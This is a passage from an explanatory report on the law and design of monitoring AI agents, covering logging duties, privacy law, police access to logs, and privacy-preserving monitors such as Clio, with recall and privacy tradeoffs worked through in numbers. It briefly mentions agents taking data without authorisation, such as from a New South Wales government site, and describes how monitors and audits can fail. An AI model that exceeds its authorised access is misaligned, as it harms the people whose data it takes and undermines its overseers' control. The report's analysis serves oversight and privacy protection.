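From then on, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically so that people can trace faults and check how it is working. The company that provides the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. The organisation that uses it must also assign competent people to oversee it.

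Keeping logs for six months would have preserved the evidence of the agents' visit to the New South Wales government site, which OpenAI discovered three to four months later. But the Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so these rules probably wouldn't have covered agents in OpenAI's own tests. An ordinary booking agent probably isn't covered either, because it wouldn't count as high-risk. The rules would cover an employer that used AI to judge its staff from their agents' logs, because evaluating workers' performance is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The employer would have to tell staff beforehand.

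The United States has only proposals of this kind at the federal level. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 3 September, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The bill would direct NIST to write standards and guidance for organisations that use agents. These would cover an up-to-date inventory of every agent on an organisation's systems, proof of who built and operates each one, and real-time monitoring, according to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, from Gottheimer's office.

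As Gottheimer's office describes it, the bill provides guidance for organisations and doesn't require agents to hold a licence. Gottheimer overstated this when he told IANS that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". An inventory would still help a hospital that doesn't know which agents its staff and suppliers have installed. It would reveal little about patients, because it lists agents and their permissions rather than what they read.

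Senator Mark Warner formally introduced another proposal, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The June draft (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) opens with the aim of promoting competition and making it easier for consumers to switch services; monitoring isn't the bill's main purpose. Online platforms with at least 50 million US customers would have to let outside agents act for their users through a suitable interface (DLA Piper, 2026).

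In return, the agents' providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency. Under the draft, as described in FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*, providers would have to keep real-time records that the user can review, and they couldn't sell her data or use it for advertising. A platform could block an agent only if its provider was unregistered, if it repeatedly enabled malicious activity or if the user withdrew her consent. Some of these details may have changed, but the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) confirmed in July that the introduced bill keeps the registry.

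Under those rules, Amazon would probably have had to admit Comet's assistant, but only if Perplexity had registered it. A public registry would also reduce large platforms' dependence on private lists such as Cloudflare's. But platforms could also use it to block a patient who runs her own agent, because she would be unregistered. Estonia's draft law, by contrast, would register agents under the people they act for.

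None of these measures would necessarily inform the people whose data an agent takes. Riley (2026) reports that in November the Washington State Attorney General's Office recommended a state law requiring organisations that use AI to tell residents if an agent gained unauthorised access to their personal information. The recommendation has no legal force. Such a law would also work only if somebody noticed the access, and an organisation that kept no logs might miss it.

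### What a monitor may collect

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers an activity log whenever its entries relate to an identifiable person. Whoever decides why and how to keep the log needs a legal ground. For monitoring, this is usually "legitimate interests", which applies only if the aim is legitimate, the data is needed to achieve it, and the interests of the people in the log do not override it.

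The GDPR's preamble lists network security and fraud prevention as legitimate interests, so security monitoring normally passes the first part of the legitimate interests test. The other two parts, necessity and the balance against people's rights, depend on what the monitor collects. A deployer that records "notes app, health data, 640 characters" has a much better case than one that stores the medication list itself. An employer that keeps every request for a year to see who works hardest would probably fail, because it can assess people's work without keeping the medical details in their requests.

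A company with a valid legal ground for processing personal data must still collect only what it needs, avoid using the data for purposes incompatible with the original one, and delete or anonymize the data once it no longer needs it. A deployer that collects logs to detect leaks therefore can't simply reuse them for advertising.

A legitimate interest isn't enough to justify processing health data. The GDPR forbids it unless a specific exception applies, such as explicit consent. This is a problem for a monitoring model that reads whole sessions, because it will come across health details even when it is looking for something else. A user can consent for herself but not for a colleague who mentions his illness in an email to her. Removing the text and keeping only a record of the agent's actions may not solve the problem. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that an online order for medicine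 can be health data even if the medicine needs no prescription, so a record that an agent ordered from a pharmacy could also count.

Scripts that detect agents must also comply with the ePrivacy Directive, another EU law already in force. Its Article 5(3) requires a visitor's consent before a site stores information on her device or reads information from it, even if the information doesn't identify her. It exempts only access whose sole purpose is to transmit a communication and access that is strictly necessary for an online service she has explicitly requested.

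The rule therefore has no general exemption for security or bot detection. European data-protection authorities concluded in 2014 that it covers browser fingerprints. They have also accepted that some security measures, such as detecting repeated failed logins, are strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. A clinic could make a similar argument for a brief check when somebody pays a deposit, but its argument for recording the pointer movements of everyone who looks up its opening hours would be much weaker.

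Consent doesn't solve this, because an agent trying to avoid detection could refuse. A clinic can rely more on data its server receives anyway, such as the time of a request and the network address, though the GDPR still applies to that data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an explicit exemption for keeping a service secure. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 already lists detecting fraud as a purpose that can count as strictly necessary for a requested service.

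The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR, so people there often sue over intercepted communications or broken promises. Engadget's *Perplexity hit with class action lawsuit over Comet browser's privacy lapse* describes one such case. Users of Perplexity's Comet browser allege that it sends the company the full address of every page they visit, even if they have switched off access to their browsing history and never opened the assistant. Those addresses can contain search terms or account numbers. No court has ruled on the allegation.

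### Keeping logs and deleting personal data

Suppose that in 2028 a customer applies for a loan from a European bank that uses an AI agent to assess her creditworthiness. A month later she withdraws the application and asks the bank to delete her data. The AI Act requires the bank to keep the agent's logs for at least six months, while the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased.

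The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other law, "in particular" data-protection law, provides otherwise. The more sensible reading is that a general request for deletion doesn't override this minimum, because the right to erasure doesn't apply where EU or national law requires a company to keep the data. A specific law that set a shorter period would override it. Under an overly literal reading, each rule would defer to the other, and the bank couldn't tell which to follow. No court has tested this, since the logging duty doesn't apply yet.

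The exception protects only what the bank has to keep, so different parts of the record get different treatment:

| What the bank holds | When she asks, after one month | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Time, model version, type of data checked and result | Keep | Delete, unless the bank still needs it to trace faults or another law requires it |
| Full bank statements copied into the log | Delete, unless the bank needs them to trace faults or another law requires them | The same |
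| A copy saved for training new models | Normally delete | Should already be gone |

Banking law may require the bank to keep some of these records for much longer, and the bank can keep what it needs to defend a legal claim. It should design the log to separate the required entries from the rest. Otherwise, it may have to edit thousands of records by hand or keep data it has no right to keep.

Until December 2027, the bank can't cite the AI Act's logging duty to refuse a deletion request. It has to rely on another legal duty or on its legitimate interest in security. If it relies on that interest and she objects, it must show compelling reasons that outweigh hers.

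A court order can create the same conflict. In May 2025, the US court hearing The New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had asked it to delete. The duty to preserve new conversations ended that September. The GDPR lets a company refuse a deletion request if it has a legal duty to keep the data, but only if that duty comes from EU law or the law of an EU member state. To refuse European users' requests, OpenAI would have needed another exception, such as the one for legal claims.

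### When the government asks for an agent's logs

The police may also want logs that a company keeps for safety. In the United States, investigators generally need a warrant for anything that counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment. Under the third-party doctrine, courts held for decades that people lose this protection for information they give to a company, such as the numbers they dial or their bank records.

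The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in Carpenter v. United States (2018), holding that police conducted a search when they obtained 127 days of a suspect's phone location records from mobile carriers. The records revealed a great deal about his life, such records let police trace almost anyone's past movements, and he could hardly avoid creating them if he carried a phone.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended this protection on 29 June. After a bank robbery, police had asked Google about every phone within 150 metres of the bank in the half-hour before and after the crime, and eventually received three names. The government argued that such a short period didn't count as a search, and that users had chosen to share their locations with Google. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, rejected both arguments. (The first resembles a reason the court gave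 for upholding Remote ID, though drone pilots broadcast their positions openly.)

The Court hasn't ruled on AI agents, but its reasoning in Chatrie can be applied to a personal agent's logs:

| Consideration | Google's location records | A personal agent's logs |
|---|---|---|
| How much they reveal | Position to within 20 metres, about every two minutes | Requests, drafts, purchases and sometimes the reasons for them |
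| Whether police can look back | Yes, for any user who switched the service on | Yes, for as long as the deployer keeps the logs |
| Whether the record is the user's own | Users consult it as a personal journal | Users can often see their requests, but rarely the monitor's notes |

The first two considerations favour protection at least as strongly as they did for location records. The third is mixed, but Carpenter protected phone records that most users never see. The Court also likened Google's records to emails and calendars, which are among the things an agent reads. Police will therefore probably need a warrant to get one suspect's sessions. They may still be able to get the payment firm's record of the deposit without one, because the Court still distinguishes bank records from these more revealing data.

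A request for every user whose agent searched for a particular drug last week is harder to assess. It resembles the request in Chatrie, because the police start without a suspect and nearly everyone in the results is innocent. The Court left a lower court to decide whether that warrant was specific enough and whether the police had good enough grounds at each step. Such requests can multiply quickly. Google received 982 location requests like the one in Chatrie in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 it moved the location records onto users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer these requests.

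The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so it generally doesn't stop a deployer from reporting a user on its own initiative, as OpenAI considered doing before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Other laws may limit what a deployer can hand over.

In Europe, the leading case on mass collection is Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in May 2021. It concerned Britain's programme of bulk interception of communications, which Snowden had revealed. The court accepted that a state may use bulk interception for national security, but found that the British system of the time violated the rights to privacy and free expression.

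The court's test covers the whole process, from collecting the data to searching it, having analysts read it, and storing or sharing the results. The interference with privacy grows at each stage, so the state needs what it called "end-to-end safeguards". A body independent of the government must authorise the operation at the outset. The state must assess at each stage whether the operation is necessary and proportionate, and independent bodies must supervise it and review it afterwards. The British system failed partly because a minister had approved the warrants, and partly because applications for them didn't describe the kinds of search terms analysts would use.

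Suppose a European government ordered a deployer to send it a copy of every agent session, so that software could search the sessions for signs of terrorism. Under this test, the order could be lawful, but only if an independent body approved it and knew what categories of search terms the government planned to use. Terms linked to a particular person, such as the patient's email address, would need further internal approval. The law would also have to limit how long the government could keep the sessions and set out when it must destroy them. A request for one named suspect's logs would involve much less data, but the government would still need a clear legal basis and have to show that the request was necessary and proportionate.

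## Collecting less while still detecting misuse

European law requires a company to collect only the data it needs, and how much data monitoring requires depends on the monitor's design. A deployer can choose where the monitor runs, what it records, who can open the records and how long to keep them. Most choices that protect privacy also cause the monitor to miss more misuse, though for some the increase is only slight.

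### Where the check runs

The least intrusive place for a check is the user's device. Before the booking agent submits the clinic's form, a program on the patient's phone could compare the form with the limits she set and stop the agent from sending her medication list, and nothing about her would have to leave the phone. This works well against an agent's mistakes, because the patient wants the check to succeed. It is a poor defence against a user who wants the agent to do harm, and it can't detect the combined effect of hundreds of agents.

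A deployer that hosts the agent can instead run the monitor in a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted and isolated so that even the company running the machine shouldn't be able to read it. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) describes a Google service that runs cloud AI models this way. A monitor run this way could read the whole form and release only the alert "health data in the wrong field".

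Users then have to trust both the hardware and the program inside it, since the hardware would not protect them from a program that released the full form. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system for usage statistics in which devices encrypt their data so that only processing steps approved in advance can open it. Outsiders can inspect those steps, according to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, but this protects users only if somebody competent does inspect them.

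### What the records contain and who can open them

If the monitor has to leave a record, it can often store a description of the action, such as "notes app, health data, 640 characters", without the content. Chan and colleagues also suggest limiting monitoring to high-stakes areas, such as agents' dealings with the financial or legal system.

Investigators sometimes need more than action records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep complete logs, including prompts, reasoning and the web pages an agent read, for a default initial period. Developers could extend that period if an investigation requires it, or set a longer one from the start if the agent works where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. A deployer can combine complete and minimal logging by keeping content for days and action records for months. In the New South Wales case,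 which OpenAI discovered after at least 91 days, the action records would still have shown when the agents visited and how much they took, though perhaps not what they took.

Some customers have agreements that forbid the deployer from keeping any of their data. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* acknowledges that this may make a full investigation impossible, and suggests strict rules on who qualifies for such agreements.

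The deployer can also store activity under random codes and keep the list that matches codes to accounts separately, with a different team. A written rule would specify when the two may be joined, for instance only after a second check has confirmed the alert and two people have approved. This protects users from casual snooping but doesn't make them anonymous. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised and even aggregated data. A medical appointment and a train ticket from one small station may be enough to identify an employee. Changing the codes every month makes identification harder, but it also hides gradual changes, such as an agent's permissions growing slowly from March to July.

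Reviewers can start with a session's action record, move on to a summary without names, and read the content only if the case is still unclear. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how Anthropic uses layers of summaries to monitor agents that operate a computer, though they call this early research.

Finally, the system should record every person who opens a session, with the time and the reason. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) warns that most agents write to a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite. It recommends storage that accepts new entries but reveals any change to old ones. The same kind of storage would suit the log of reviewers, since they may also have a reason to alter it.

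### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic's Clio, which the company introduced in 2024, is designed to show how people use its Claude models without anyone reading their conversations. It works like this:

1. **Extract features.** An AI model reads each conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user wanted, leaving out private details. Ordinary software computes simpler features, such as the number of messages.
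2. **Cluster.** Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar requests get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups them.
3. **Drop small groups.** Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts.
4. **Summarise.** A model reads a sample of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
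5. **Check.** A model grades each description for privacy, and Clio removes those that fail.

An analyst might learn that 40,000 people asked for help with medical appointments, but not who they were. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 invented conversations in 15 languages. Clio put 94% of them in the correct one of 20 categories, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. Accuracy varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a similar set about harmful subjects, which is more relevant to safety monitoring, accuracy fell to 84%. The researchers think this was partly because Claude had been evasive both when writing the test conversations and when sorting them.

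In a privacy test, an AI model graded 5,000 real conversations at three stages. It found private information in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The last result is weaker evidence than it appears because there are far fewer clusters than conversations. If the average cluster held 100 conversations, there were only 50 descriptions to grade. By the rule of three, up to 6% of descriptions could still contain private information.

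Anthropic also uses Clio to find misuse, with much weaker privacy protections. For this, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. The company's help page, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, describes Clio as extracting only general patterns, but that description covers its use for research and aggregate analysis of product use.

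The safety version of Clio found a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation broke the rules. It also revealed false alarms from Anthropic's other monitors, which had flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing combat statistics. Tamkin and colleagues say Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

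### What outsiders found

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a 2026 pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote the questions but received only cluster descriptions and counts.

Mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. If a question required Claude to identify a problem in every conversation, Claude would find one even where nothing had gone wrong. A monitor that used such a question would greatly overstate misconduct. Anthropic now recommends always allowing the answer "nothing notable".

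Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes an outside privacy audit of the pilot. A team at Imperial College London had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the clusters Anthropic was about to publish. The team identified nobody but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially. Anthropic's staff had already reviewed every cluster by hand, so the audit tested the finished release rather than the automated system alone.

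Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, assumed a stronger attacker, who can add conversations to the data and already knows a little about the target. They ran their own copy of Clio on invented medical chats mixed with 1,000 others. When the copy ran on Qwen models, an attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the person's illness from up to 65% of the medical chats and was almost never wrong. With Claude models, the figure was 17%. It fell to 2% in a pool of 100,000 chats, even though the attacker knew five symptoms.

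Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical. It publishes a study's time window only afterwards, and the planted conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could have the missing information, and that the audit didn't consider this. (One of them, Peter Kairouz of Google, also worked on a rival system.)

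Both results can be right. The audit is decent evidence that a stranger can't identify users from the published clusters, and the attack shows that Clio's protections aren't guaranteed. Anthropic is probably right that the risk to an ordinary user is small today, but it will grow if many more outsiders help design studies.

### Differential privacy

The rival system does offer a guarantee. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what a company publishes:

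Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Here M is the method that produces the report, x and x′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and E is any set of possible reports. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

Suppose a deployer wants to publish how many sessions involved a cancer clinic. The true count is 120 with the patient's session and 119 without it. The deployer adds random noise, typically about 1/ε in size, so at ε = 1 it might publish 118 or 121. Ignoring δ, any published number is then at most e (about 2.7) times as likely with her session as without it. Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that her session was in the count could become at most 73% sure. At ε = 0.1 the limit falls to 52.5%, but the noise grows to about 10.

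Differential privacy suits reports on trends, because noise of 10 hardly matters in a count of 40,000. The protection weakens as reports accumulate, since ten reports at ε = 0.1 add up to ε = 1. It also depends on what counts as a record. Urania protects single conversations, so someone with 30 of them gets much less protection overall. One part of Google's system uses ε = 1 per user, covering everything a person contributes to it, according to slides published by USENIX, a computing association.

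Urania groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. It then counts keywords from a fixed list, adds noise to those counts, and has a model write the summary from only the most common keywords. Its privacy guarantee therefore doesn't depend on a model following an instruction to leave out names. The summaries are less detailed, however, because they are built from a few keywords and can't describe anything the list doesn't cover.

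The guarantee also covers only the published summaries, and the company still holds the conversations. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* addresses this by combining cryptography with secure hardware, so Google obtains only totals.

Differential privacy can't by itself identify one offending agent. Suppose a differentially private report with ε = 1 lists suspicious sessions, including 95% of the unauthorised ones. Replacing an unauthorised session with an innocent one means removing one record and adding another, which can reduce the session's chance of being listed by a factor of at most e², or about 7.4. The report would therefore also list at least 12.9% of innocent sessions, or about 1.3 million a day for a deployer with 10 million sessions a day.

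A deployer can still use a private report to decide where to look. If the number of agents opening a shared document jumps from 50 to 400, the deployer can check the agents that opened it. That check needs identifiable records, so the report's privacy guarantee doesn't cover it.

### Three designs for the same deployer

In this example, the deployer handles 10 million sessions a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is unauthorised. All error rates and storage periods below are illustrative assumptions. Each session contains data about ten people, and reviewers always judge correctly once they have read the content.

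- **Full content.** The deployer keeps everything for 180 days. It uses the two automated checks from the earlier example, which catch 95% and then 90% of the real cases that reach them.
- **Action records with staged access.** The deployer keeps action records for 180 days but deletes content after two days, except in confirmed cases. The first check sees only actions, so it catches 80% of real cases and flags 0.5% of innocent ones. The second opens the content of flagged sessions automatically and works as before. A reviewer then sees the actions and a summary without names, and dismisses 60% of the innocent cases and 5% of the real ones before opening the rest.
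- **Aggregate reports only.** Software counts types of activity each day, and the deployer then deletes the sessions.

| | Full content | Action records, staged access | Aggregate reports only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for single sessions | 85.5% | 68.4% | 0% |
| Sessions with content in storage | 1.8 billion | About 20 million | None after the daily count |
| Action records in storage | 1.8 billion | 1.8 billion | None after the daily count |
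| Sessions whose content a person reads each day | 1,355 | 884 | 0 |
| People whose content a person reads each day | 13,550 | 8,840 | 0 |

Staged access spares 4,710 people a day from having their data seen by a reviewer, but it misses 171 more unauthorised sessions. If half of those sessions each leak data about 20 people, 1,710 more people have their data leaked. On these numbers alone, keeping full content is better if a leak to a stranger is more than about 2.8 times as bad as exposure to a reviewer, which is quite plausible.

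The risk of someone stealing the stored content changes the answer. A thief would get about 90 times as many sessions under the full-content design as under staged access. If a theft is as bad as a leak for each person affected, staged access does less harm overall as long as the yearly chance of such a theft is above roughly 1 in 30,000. Few companies could honestly promise a lower chance. The calculation counts a person once for each session they appear in, and it leaves out what a thief could learn from the action records alone.

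Staged access also helps more when the automated checks are poor. If the second check kept 20% of innocent sessions instead of 1%, people would read 10,854 sessions a day under the full-content design and 4,684 with staged access.

Recall in practice could be lower under both designs. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that agents that operate a computer are substantially harder to monitor than chatbots, even when the monitor can see the agent's reasoning. Aggregate reports don't flag individual sessions, but they may reveal a pattern that both session monitors miss, and adding them to the staged design would expose little more about users.

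### Judging a monitor before and after launch

A deployer can estimate recall before launch by planting test cases. OpenAI and Anthropic do this for their internal agents with invented transcripts that contain harmful actions, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. If the staged design caught 274 of 400 planted cases, its recall on cases like those would probably be between 64% and 73%. The deployer should keep planting cases after launch without telling the reviewers, because agents change and reviewers get tired.

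The deployer should measure error rates separately for groups such as people who use screen readers or make bookings for several relatives. To show that a group's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, the deployer needs about 3,000 innocent sessions from that group without a false alarm. It also has to know who belongs to the group, which may be sensitive, so asking for volunteers is better than guessing membership from everyone's behaviour.

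People need a way to appeal, and they can use it only if they know that the monitor affected them. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal quickly enough to save the patient's appointment. The share of successful appeals gives some idea of how often the monitor is wrong, but many people won't bother to appeal.

The Imperial audit tested whether published summaries exposed users. An audit of a misuse monitor would also have to cover recall, false alarms and the log of who opened which sessions. Annamalai and colleagues argue that privacy audits are most informative when they assume a stronger attacker than the one who seems most practical today. Audits of misuse monitors should do the same, because deployers have an interest in believing that their attackers are weak.

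Before launch, the deployer should write down what would make it switch the monitor off. In the staged design, 77% of the sessions whose content people read are real cases. The deployer might switch the monitor off if that share stays below 10% for a month, if recall on planted cases falls below 50%, or if the reviewers' log has any unexplained entry. While the monitor is off, the agent should lose its riskier permissions. For example, it should have to ask the patient before paying a deposit. The monitor should also have an expiry date, like the one security managers are advised to set for an agent's independence, so that somebody has to justify keeping it.
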